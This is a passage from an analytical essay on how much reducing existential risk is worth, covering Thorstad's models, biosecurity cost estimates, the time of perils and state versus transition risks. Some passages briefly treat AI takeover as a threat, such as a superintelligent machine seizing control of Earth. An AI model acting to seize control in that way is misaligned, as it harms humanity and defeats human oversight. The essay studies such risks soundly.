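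The AI estimate is the least certain, since Greaves and MacAskill say no hard quantitative evidence exists for it, but AI would stay first even if their guess were a thousand times too high. They deliberately chose an expensive, general programme for the pandemic row, so more targeted work could do much better. By these figures, the early asteroid survey reduced risk more per dollar than the pandemic programme, although the pandemic risk was about seventy times as large. The search for the remaining giant asteroids comes last because astronomers have already found nearly all of them.

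## How much future is gained by removing one early risk

How much future a million dollars gains depends on how much risk it removes and how long humanity would then survive. A later danger can shorten that time, so removing more risk does not necessarily gain more future.

### Two dangers in sequence

Suppose humanity faces a 10% chance of destruction from an early danger and, if it survives, a 50% chance from a later one. Neither danger affects the other. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Removing the early danger raises humanity's chance of survival to 50%, and removing the later one raises it to 90%.

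Swapping the two dangers changes none of these figures, because the product is the same in either order. Order can still matter because of who is able to act when, as in the earlier example of two generations, or because of the value of the years between the dangers.

*B* is the value of the years between the two dangers, and *F* is the value of everything after both. If nobody does anything, the expected value is 0.9*B* + 0.45*F*. Removing the early danger adds 0.1*B* + 0.05*F*, while removing the later one adds 0.45*F*, so removing the early danger is better only if *B* is more than four times *F*. If the dangers are a century apart and humanity could last for thousands of centuries afterwards, *B* is far too small. If the later danger is the brightening Sun, perhaps a billion years away, *B* could easily be large enough.

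It may not be possible to remove a danger entirely, so we should also compare small reductions. Reducing the early danger by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving both by 0.91 × 0.5 − 0.45, or half a percentage point. Reducing the later danger by one point raises it by 0.9 points. A small reduction therefore helps more when applied to the larger danger, because humanity is more likely to survive the smaller one and benefit.

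Elga, Zhu and Griffiths discuss this effect in a study of how to allocate resources among risks. In an online exchange about the study, Elga considered two dangers, one that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and another that it has a 99% chance of surviving. A small increase in the first chance raises the overall chance of survival 10% more than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the difference is about 24%. Elga agreed with a reader that the difference is modest when each risk is below 10%, and added that Ord notes in Appendix D of *The Precipice* that the effect matters little when all risks are close to zero.

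Ord estimates that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe from AI this century and a 96.7% chance of avoiding one from engineered pandemics. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point is therefore worth about 7% more than cutting the pandemic risk by one point. That gap is tiny compared with the differences in cost between projects. It matters only when some danger is very large. For example, if a later danger had a 99% chance of destroying humanity, removing an early danger of 1% would raise the chance of surviving both from 0.99% to 1%.

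### A future with the same risk in every century

The two-danger example assumes that humanity is safe after the second danger. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), Ord presented a model in which risk never goes away, and found the value of reducing it to be "large, but not overwhelming". Thorstad calls this the Simple Model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

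It makes three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and a catastrophe means extinction, after which there is no further value. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*V* = *v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …].

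Multiplying the series in brackets by 1 − *r* gives the same series without its first term. The difference between the two is therefore 1 − *r*, and it is also *r* times the whole series. This gives

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *V* for everything afterwards, for a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

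Removing this century's entire risk gains only one century, whether the risk is high or low. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it shortens the future that follows by the same factor. If the risk is 20% per century, the value of the future rises from four centuries to five, and if it is 2%, from 49 to 50. Humanity is certain to reach the next century, but then faces the same dangers as before.

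This puts a low limit on the value of small reductions. Thorstad imagines an action that cuts this century's risk by one trillionth. If 10 billion people live through the century, the century is worth a trillion years of life, so the action gains one life-year. Lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

### Relative and absolute reductions

Halving a risk of 20% may be much harder than halving a risk of 2%. The two are equally valuable in the Simple Model because *f* is a relative reduction, a fraction of the existing risk. If *f* is instead an absolute reduction, a fixed number of percentage points, this century's risk falls from *r* to *r* − *f* and the gain is *f* × *v*/*r*, which is larger when *r* is small.

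| Risk per century | Expected future, in centuries | Gain from halving this century's risk | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whether to measure a reduction in risk as a fraction or an absolute amount depends on the work being done. Inspections that catch a tenth of all attempts to build a dangerous weapon reduce the risk by the same fraction, however large the risk is. Removing one danger of known size is an absolute reduction, which is usually what people mean when they argue about which danger to deal with first.

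By Ord's estimates, removing one early risk gains little if risk stays constant. If every later century carried the same one in six risk as this one, surviving this century would give humanity six more centuries on average. Removing the 10% risk from AI in this century alone would then gain 0.1 × 6 centuries, or 60 years. Removing this century's natural risks other than disease would gain about 22 days, and removing them from every future century would gain about four months. Natural dangers are a low priority while total risk stays this high, because humanity would probably not survive long enough to face them.

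The Simple Model also implies that reducing an earlier risk is worth more, because humanity might not reach the later one. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 25% more than cutting the next century's by the same amount. If the risk is 0.1%, the advantage is only 0.1%. A higher risk strengthens the case for tackling early dangers first, but makes a one-point reduction in either century's risk less valuable.

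### Why some estimates are so much larger

Many writers reach far higher values than the Simple Model gives by multiplying a reduction in risk by the value of everything humanity could achieve. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom assumed that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

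Thorstad replies that Bostrom's calculation requires a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time during the billion years. People today mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about 2 in a million per century, which is about 100,000 times lower than 20%. Even a minute reduction in cumulative risk would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

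In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord argues that work against a near-future risk can have expected value proportional to humanity's whole long-term potential. This is compatible with the Simple Model, because doubling *v* in every century doubles the value of the work. But the work saves only humanity's expected future, and most of humanity's potential may lie in centuries it is very unlikely to reach.

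### What other dangers do to the value of biosecurity

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to the cost-effectiveness estimates by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. They assumed that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce the existential risk from biological threats by 1%. Extinction would eliminate 10^16 life-years, equivalent to a population of 10 billion lasting a million years. With the 2% risk from the 2008 survey, the spending would save 0.02 × 0.01 × 10^16, or 2 trillion life-years, at about 12 cents each. With a risk of 0.05%, the survey's median for natural pandemics, each life-year would cost $5.

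Like the asteroid estimates, these figures leave out background risk, meaning all the other dangers that would remain. Thorstad divides the total risk *r* into a biological part *b* and a part from everything else, and keeps the population at 10 billion. If the spending reduces *b* by 1% in every century, it adds

10^12 × 0.01*b* / [*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)]

life-years. For a biological risk of 2% and a total risk of 20%, that is about 5 billion life-years, and the cost rises from 12 cents to $50 each. Thorstad gives a corrected range of $50 to $200 for the survey-based estimates. The upper figure should be about $2,000, because he uses 0.5% as the lower estimate of biological risk where Millett and Snyder-Beattie have 0.05%.

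Thorstad also calculates the cost if the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century, a reduction that adds 10^12 × 0.01*b*/*r* life-years. This version fits the original proposal better, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the $250 billion as the price of one century's protection. The table uses Thorstad's formulas to give the cost per life-year for all three of their estimates of biological risk, with the lower survey figure corrected.

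| Source of the biological risk estimate | Original cost | Total risk 20%, reduction in every century | Total risk 20%, reduction this century only | Total risk 1%, reduction this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Research on dangerous viruses | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
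| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

In the last column, the survey row uses a biological risk of at most 1%, because biological risk is part of the total risk and cannot be larger than it.

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. When the total risk is 20% and the reduction lasts one century, none of the estimates is that low. Many are still below $100,000, which rich countries typically consider a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. After the correction, biosecurity therefore no longer looks exceptionally cost-effective, but it still looks like good public spending.

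The correction cancels out when we compare work on one of this century's existential risks with work on another, much as the size of the future did earlier.

### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries might be better than this one because more people are alive, or because they live longer and happier lives. Everything after this century depends on surviving it, so removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk *r* raises the chance of survival from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*. The expected value of the future then rises by *fr*/(1 − *r*) of its original amount, however value grows from century to century.

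Thorstad first considers linear growth, in which the hundredth century is worth 100 times as much as the first. The value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*², and the gain from reducing this century's risk is *fv*/*r*. Under quadratic growth, the hundredth century is worth 10,000 times as much as the first, and the gain is *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, adds cubic growth, which might occur if humanity settled space in all directions at a steady speed. The table shows the gain, measured in present centuries, from reducing this century's risk by a tenth.

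| Growth in value | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes survival more valuable at every level of risk, but it raises the value far more for optimists than for pessimists. Most of the extra value lies in distant centuries, which humanity has little chance of reaching at a risk of 20%. Even so, reducing risk by two percentage points is worth 60 centuries, so a pessimist who expects cubic growth to start now has a strong reason to do it. Thorstad replies that cubic growth probably won't start now. Population forecasts point to a decline, and a civilisation in space would have to keep expanding in every direction for a very long time.

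A model by Christian Tarsney, which Thorstad examines, delays the expansion by a thousand years. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars to give people 10,000 years of healthy life with certainty and spending it to make humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. If humanity then spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, the second option is better as long as extinction risk afterwards is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changes the model so that settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on to a star five light-years away, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

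Exponential growth can remove the limit. If each century is worth *a* times as much as the last, the expected value of the future is infinite whenever *a*(1 − *r*) is at least 1. At a risk of 20%, value would only have to grow by 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year, but it would have to do so forever. *High risk, low reward* rejects such endless growth as implausible. If income per person kept growing at the rate forecast for this century, about 2.1% a year, the world average would rise from $12,000 to more than 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. A person's wellbeing also does not grow in proportion to income.

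### If the reduction lasts

Some work could reduce risk for longer than a century, for instance by founding an institution that survives its founders. In the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next *N* centuries gains exactly *N* centuries, because humanity gets through them safely and then faces the same prospects as today.

A permanent reduction can do much better. If someone reduces the risk by a fraction *f* in every century, the gain is

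[*f*/(1 − *f*)] × *v*/*r*.

Thorstad calculates that, at a starting risk of 20%, permanently reducing the risk by 10% gains only five ninths of a century, while permanently reducing it by 90%, to 2%, gains 45 centuries. The gain grows without limit as the reduction approaches 100%, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would remove existential risk forever.

The formula implies that removing the last danger is worth much more than removing the first. Suppose two recurring dangers each carry a 10% risk per century and, as in Thorstad's calculation, never strike in the same century. The total risk is then 20% per century, and the future is worth four centuries. Permanently removing one danger lowers the risk to 10% and adds five centuries. Removing the other afterwards makes the future endless in this model. Someone who judges each danger separately, while the other is still there, will undervalue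 removing both.

Permanent reductions in risk also depend on people who are not yet alive. Thorstad points out that a generation that takes care to avoid a catastrophe makes the sacrifices, while most of the benefit goes to people born much later. The present generation cannot monitor its successors or punish them for carelessness.

### People alive now

An extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, and preventing it would benefit them even if humanity died out a century later. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* roughly estimates this benefit using a world population of 7.6 billion, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total. Preventing a one in a million chance of this would save 247,000 life-years on average. At $100 per life-year, it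 would be worth spending almost $25 million.

A person who cares only about people already alive should prefer to remove the earlier of two equally large dangers, even if nobody could ever remove the later one. If we use the same average remaining lifespan for everyone, present people would lose only 12.5 years each, or 95 billion life-years in total, in a catastrophe twenty years from now. They would lose almost nothing in a catastrophe a century from now.

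Millett and Snyder-Beattie made similar calculations, discounting future benefits by 5% a year. The survey's risk estimates give a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, which is within the usual limits for healthcare in rich countries. Their other estimates give at least $190,000. Thorstad's correction would barely change these figures, because a risk of 20% per century adds only about 0.22% a year to the 5% discount rate.

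*High risk, low reward* accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to be worth doing for present people alone. It disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, so someone can accept its whole argument and still think that governments should spend much more on preventing pandemics.

### If humanity shrinks

The Simple Model may also overestimate the gain from removing risk, because it assumes that later centuries will be as populous as this one. If birth rates stay low and each century is worth half as much as the one before, the whole future is worth only as much as the present century, even with no risk. With a 20% risk in every century, it is worth two thirds as much, so removing all existential risk forever would add only a third of the present century's value.

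Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden use population forecasts to question the special importance of extinction. They accept that all future lives count equally, according to *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, an EA Forum summary of their chapter. But the usual argument for prioritizing extinction also assumes that the population recovers fully from any lesser catastrophe. If people no longer have more children whenever resources allow, a war that kills half of humanity could leave every later generation smaller. Thorstad reports their conclusion that wars and famines in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by 1% to 10% as much as extinction would.

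This would raise the priority of early dangers that are unlikely to kill everyone. If a nuclear war that humanity would survive had a 10% chance this century and would do a hundredth as much lasting damage as extinction, it would deserve as much weight as a 0.1% risk of extinction. Ord's estimate of the total existential risk from nuclear war is also 0.1%.

### Whether risk has to stay constant

Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, which builds on Ord's model, criticises the model for being unable to handle periods shorter than a century. Dangers that arrive in 2038 and 2090 fall in the same period, so the model cannot be used to calculate what removing the first would gain before the second arrives. Shorter periods matter more if the risk changes quickly, but barely change the overall result if it is constant. At a constant yearly rate equivalent to 20% per century,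 the average wait for a catastrophe is about 450 years, close to the model's four complete centuries.

The assumption of constant risk matters much more. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, Ord would discount the future only for the chance of catastrophe, which he thinks must vary over time. If the risk varies, we have to separate current risk from later risk, and surviving this century is worth *v*/*r* only if *r* is the risk in later centuries. Today's risk determines how much there is to remove, but it does not shorten the future of people who have already survived it.

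*High risk, low reward* illustrates the difference with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of living through it and should try hard to survive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

The value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% therefore depends heavily on later risk. The reduction gains 0.1 centuries if later risk stays at 20%, 0.04 centuries if it rises to 50%, and 200 centuries if it falls to 0.01%.

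Even a small chance of such a fall can dominate the calculation. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% forever and a 1% chance that it drops to 0.01% after this century. Surviving this century is then worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 105 centuries. The two-point reduction gains 2.1 centuries, 21 times as much as under constant risk. About 95% of that gain comes from the 1% chance that risk drops.

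## Whether danger falls once the early risks are passed

Writers usually credit the astronomer Carl Sagan with the idea that danger will fall. In *Pale Blue Dot*, he imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering science and quickly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some limit how that power is used and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the rest die out. *High risk, low reward* turns this into the quantitative hypothesis that existential risk will stay high for several centuries, then drop to a low level if humanity survives.

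Ord calls the condition after existential risk drops "existential security." He believes humanity is very likely to fulfill its potential if it has enough time with that potential intact. If so, most of the chance of losing a great future would come from existential catastrophes, which is why he puts security first.

### What the extra time is worth

Thorstad adds the drop to the Simple Model, in which risk never changes. Each of the next *N* centuries carries a high risk *r*, and every later century carries a much lower one. *V* is the value of the future once humanity is safe. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*.

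After this century, humanity still has to get through *N* − 1 dangerous ones, and its chance of doing so is (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1). By making the safe future more likely, the work therefore adds *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1)*V*. It also adds some of the dangerous centuries themselves. Those are worth *v* for the present one, *v*(1 − *r*) for the next and so on, which comes to *v*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*]/*r* in total. Multiplying this sum by *fr* and adding the two parts gives

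gain = *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1)*V*.

The first part cannot exceed *fv*, the whole gain under constant risk, so any very large gain has to come from the second part. The table shows the total gain, in present centuries, from a 10% reduction in a risk of 20%.

| Dangerous centuries (*N*) | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
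| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but both the formula and his own table give it for 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.)

Each extra dangerous century cuts the second part by a fifth, so it halves about every three centuries. A tenfold fall in later risk multiplies it by ten, but ten more dangerous centuries would roughly cancel that gain. The time gained by surviving an early danger is therefore worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short and later risk is very low.

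With Ord's estimates, the same formula gives a gain of 60 years from removing this century's 10% risk from AI if total risk stays at one in six forever. The gain is about 83,000 years if total risk drops to 1 in 10,000 after two centuries, but only 73 years if the drop takes fifty centuries.

The later risk in the right-hand column, 1 in 10,000 per century, is also Ord's estimate for natural hazards other than disease. The column therefore describes a world in which human-caused risk has almost vanished and nobody has reduced the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes. Humanity would last about a million years on average in that world, which leaves plenty of time to work on natural hazards.

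### Wiser institutions

Sagan thought that humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise, and Ord agrees. Ord compares humanity to a young person who could grow out of recklessness by acquiring virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. *High risk, low reward* objects that neither writer explains why these virtues should grow quickly, or how they would reduce risk 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%.

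A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the harm a global catastrophe would do. Thorstad reasons that if its country holds 5% of the world's people, uniting the world would make survival at most twenty times as important to whoever decides. Even if risk fell twentyfold, to 1%, the table shows a gain of at most 1.6 centuries.

This calculation covers only how much decision-makers care about survival. A united world would also have no great powers to fight a nuclear war or race to build new weapons, so unity could remove some dangers however much people cared. It would do less to stop a small group from engineering a pandemic.

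To give the future more weight, some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, and citizens' assemblies can represent those generations too. Thorstad accepts that such reforms help, but doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are. Wiser institutions might well lower the risk, but there is little evidence that they would lower it two-thousandfold, or do so within a few centuries.

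### Settlement beyond Earth

Sagan also thought that every civilisation would have to settle other worlds to survive. Settlements would protect people well against natural disasters, because asteroids or supervolcanoes are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But on Ord's figures, natural hazards other than disease make up less than a thousandth of this century's total risk.

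Human-caused dangers can spread between planets. Thorstad asks whether a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had taken control of Earth, or whether people who had released a deadly pathogen on Earth would be unable to get it to another planet.

Suppose that each settlement has a 20% chance of destruction per century, independently of the others. The chance that six settlements would all be destroyed in the same century is then about 1 in 16,000. But if one percentage point of the 20% comes from dangers that reach every settlement, the risk of losing them all stays at 1% or more per century, however many there are.

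The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that the distance between stars would help protect humanity, because if nothing travels faster than light, people in one star system could have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from another. Thorstad replies that humanity will not spread that widely for many millennia. If the dangerous period lasts even 20 centuries, the largest gain in the table is 3 centuries. Other critics expect space settlement to increase risk, for instance by causing wars.

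### Richer societies

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) gives an economic reason to expect danger to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying, so they should become willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety.

If each doubling of income adds half as much to people's wellbeing as the doubling before, giving up 1% of income hurts half as much after each doubling. A society that would once have paid 1% of its income for some reduction in risk should therefore pay at least 7.5% for the same reduction when it is eight times richer.

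Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising while a country industrialises and falling once its people can afford to clean up. They call the resulting upside-down U an environmental Kuznets curve, and Aschenbrenner's model produces an existential version of it. Workers in the model make either consumer goods, *C*, or safety goods, *H*, and the risk in each period is

risk = constant × *C*^ε × *H*^(−β).

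If both kinds of output grow tenfold, risk changes by a factor of 10^(ε − β). *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) distinguishes three cases. When ε is smaller than β, growth lowers risk even if people's priorities never change. When ε is somewhat larger, risk rises at first, then falls as society moves workers into safety. When ε is much larger, risk grows too fast for any such shift to save humanity.

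Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he has several objections. In the model, risk comes from consumption, whereas the people who most fear AI and engineered pandemics think it comes from technology. Adding more workers can't always make us safer, and some safety technologies are dangerous themselves. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but real governments have short election cycles, and each would rather leave protecting the world to others.

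A new model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, meets the complaint about consumption. Risk now rises with the level of technology, *A*, and with the fraction *x* of possible consumption that society allows itself:

risk = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β, and consumption = *A* × *x*.

Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and technology becomes sixteen times as advanced. With no restrictions, risk becomes sixteen times as high. If society instead limits itself to an eighth of what it could consume, it still consumes twice as much as before, and risk falls to 16 × (1/8)², or a quarter of its old level. Risk can fall while consumption grows in this example because β is larger than α, which the model assumes. If α were larger than β, people could stop risk from rising only by consuming less than before.

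Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if risk also keeps falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the yearly risks must add up to a finite total. For example, if the risk per century starts at 20% and halves every century, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If it falls more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of its first level in successive centuries, the total grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain. In their model, a planner who cares little about the distant future can still reduce risk fast enough, provided that extra consumption loses its value quickly.

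This accounts for impatience but not for nations failing to cooperate. Under the same assumption about wellbeing, a country that had a twenty-fifth of the world's people and valued only their survival would have to become 25 times richer before it spent the share of income that a world government would spend today. With income growing at 2.1% a year, that would take about 155 years. At a risk of 20% per century, the delay would cut humanity's chance of reaching safety by almost 30%.

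*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an analysis of whether faster science is worth its dangers, gives the economic argument some support. It finds that models in which societies increasingly put safety before growth seem consistent with data. This is some evidence that safety spending will rise, but it doesn't show whether spending will rise quickly enough. A reader in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why many of the 2020 paper's graphs cover hundreds of years, when discussions of AI risk mostly cover 20 to 100. If the worst technologies arrive within decades, the wealth that would pay for safety may come too late.

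Advanced AI could also break the mechanism. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that people may underestimate the danger and never take the protective measures if such a system's values become fixed before they realise that growth is raising the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still defend the curve in their December revision. They argue that wherever a risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero, because growth brings technical solutions and the wealth to pay for safety.

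### Help from advanced AI

*High risk, low reward* leaves out one way risk could fall, which is that AI itself might end the dangerous period. The researcher Carl Shulman thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a state of near-zero existential risk, partly because AI that shares human goals would block threats from hostile AI and many other sources.

In a report for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard breaks the full argument into 18 premises. Five of them concern the fall in risk:

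- AI that shares human goals can deal with the other existential risks.
- It can also stop any hostile AI that people build later.
- It keeps those goals indefinitely.
- No malicious group ever gains control of it.
- No danger arrives that neither people nor AI foresaw.

Bernard finds reasons to doubt each premise. Preventing every engineered pandemic might take more surveillance than people would accept, and wars between great powers may be harder to prevent than natural disasters. He gives no probabilities for the premises, but thinks it could be very unlikely that they are all true. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, there would be a 1.8% chance that all 18 were true.

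That low figure is for an argument that claims much more than that risk will fall. Several of its premises are about ethics, animal welfare or the value of digital minds, and have no bearing on how long humanity survives. If the five above were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be 33%. They are unlikely to be independent, since an AI capable of preventing pandemics would probably be good at stopping hostile AI too. Bernard describes the list as a set of placeholders and says that some premises may not be necessary.

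### If new inventions keep bringing new risks

The usual reason for thinking that risk is high today is that people have invented new ways to destroy themselves. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins likewise expect further breakthroughs to make even more devastating weapons possible.

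The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Against Longtermism*. He argues that evolution and competition will keep rewarding some selfishness. Groups that leave precautions to others will do better, perhaps by using a technology with a 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million chance of destroying humanity each year. Stopping them might require force, which carries its own risks. Closer cooperation could also be dangerous, because a single mistake can destroy a society in which everyone depends on one system.

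He suggests that most future generations may face a risk of 1% per century or more, and points out that humanity can't survive such a risk for a million years. At 1% per century, the chance of surviving those 10,000 centuries is 0.99^10,000, which is less than 1 in 10^43. To have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk below about 1 in 14,000 per century. That is lower than Ord's estimate for natural hazards alone, so later generations would have to reduce natural risks too.

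The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on how large a risk selfish groups would accept. An annual chance of 1 in 1,000 comes to 9.5% per century, and 1 in a million to only 0.01%, the safest level in the earlier table.

In the comments on his essay, Schwitzgebel conceded that it might be reasonable to assign a 1% chance to risk becoming permanently low, most plausibly because people had spread far apart among the stars. A very long future could still matter a great deal at those odds, so he accepted that this argument cannot defeat longtermism on its own and needs to be combined with other arguments, such as how little anyone knows about which actions would make the distant future better. He still favours work to prevent extinction, but for the sake of people alive now and those who will live in the next hundred years or so.

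Whether danger eventually falls also depends on whether new dangers keep arriving or run out. If each new invention brings a 20% risk of extinction, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving five of them and about a 1% chance of surviving twenty. Bostrom expects a technologically mature civilisation to have few dangerous discoveries left to make, but nobody knows how many humanity would have to survive before reaching that point.

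### Other paths that risk could take

Risk could also fall and then rise again. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Arvo Muñoz Morán of Rethink Priorities extended the Simple Model to cover this possibility, using years instead of centuries. In one example, humanity faces a 20% risk over the next hundred years and about 1% in every century after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the next five years gains 28.6 years of a world like today's. If risk stayed at 20% per century forever, the same reduction would gain about 2.5 years. A fall to Schwitzgebel's 1% therefore makes early work about eleven times as valuable, but not astronomically valuable.

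Muñoz Morán then compares four paths, in which risk stays constant, falls once, falls and returns for a second dangerous period, or declines gradually. He calls the dangerous periods "great filters". The table converts some of his results into days or years of a world like today's. In each case someone reduces the risk by 0.01% of its level, and the columns differ in how long the reduction lasts.

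| Path of risk | 5 years | 50 years | 2,000 years | 50 years, with cubic growth in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2 days | 1.7 days | 16 days | 3.4 years |
| One dangerous period | 3.2 days | 32 days | 114 days | 546,000 years |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days | 26 days | 140 days | 441,000 years |
| Gradual decline | 0.2 days | 1.8 days | 18 days | 5.6 years |

A fall in risk multiplies the value of a 50-year reduction by about 19 when every year is equally valuable, and by 160,000 when value grows with the cube of time. The gradual decline adds very little, but that result depends on how fast risk declines and the level it settles at. These numbers come from the default settings, which users can change, and are not forecasts.

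The row with two dangerous periods is the closest to a case where removing an early danger leaves more time before a later one. Rethink Priorities considers one or more dangerous periods, or "filters", more plausible than a single time of perils, but only because the broader hypothesis includes that case among others, so this does not imply that two filters are likelier than one. A second filter lowers the value of a 50-year risk reduction by 18% according to Muñoz Morán's table, although his text gives about 25%. One more danger in the distant future therefore only slightly weakens the case for dealing with the present one, but a long series would destroy it.

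The second filter makes a reduction in risk more valuable when the reduction lasts 2,000 years, presumably because the protection is still working when danger returns. Few projects are likely to last that long. Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of most work would last more than 50 years, since politics and technology change and somebody else might eventually have done the same thing.

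## When waiting adds risk and when the order can be chosen

Surviving an early danger gives humanity more time before the later ones, and so does postponing a danger. More time isn't always safer, because some risks grow while people wait. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separated these "state risks" from "step risks", also called transition risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a certain condition lasts, while a transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another and disappears once the passage is over.

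### Asteroids, arsenals and superintelligence

Asteroids are a state risk, since people who cannot deflect them face about twice the danger in two centuries as in one. Nuclear arsenals are also a state risk. Bostrom argues that the total chance of a nuclear war grows the longer countries have no authority above them. At Ord's estimate of 0.1% per century, the existential risk from nuclear war would reach about 1% after ten centuries.

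Bostrom's main example of a transition risk is the creation of superintelligence. He thinks that if a machine goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the danger depends on how well people have prepared, and hardly at all on whether the change takes milliseconds or hours. Similarly, running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

One technology can carry both kinds of risk. Bostrom imagines a new weapon that gives every later war a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The cumulative risk would pass 50% after seven wars. Inventing the weapon later would be safer if countries used the extra years to learn to live in peace. AI could also become a state risk if computers became so cheap that anyone could build a superintelligence at home, because humanity would face the danger for as long as people kept trying.

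The EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* concludes that there is always some reason to reduce state risks as soon as possible, but no general reason for or against postponing a transition. Whether to postpone it depends on what people would do with the extra time and which state risks they would face meanwhile.

### How much risk a delay can add

Suppose that creating superintelligence now would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and that ten years of preparation would cut this to 8%. Without the delay, humanity has a 90% chance of survival. With the delay, it has to survive the ten years first and then has a 92% chance. If *S* is the chance of surviving those ten years, the two choices are equally good when

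*S* × 0.92 = 0.90,

which makes *S* about 97.8%. The delay therefore pays only if all other existential risks add less than about 2.2% over the decade, or 0.22% a year. More generally, a delay of *T* years that cuts a transition risk from *p* to *q* breaks even when the other risks have a yearly rate of

ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)] / *T*.

The table applies this formula to a ten-year delay that starts from a risk of 10%.

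| Transition risk after the delay | Highest other risk at which the delay pays, per year | The same, per century |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.011% | 1.1% |
| 9.5% | 0.055% | 5.4% |
| 9% | 0.11% | 10.5% |
| 8% | 0.22% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.54% | 42% |

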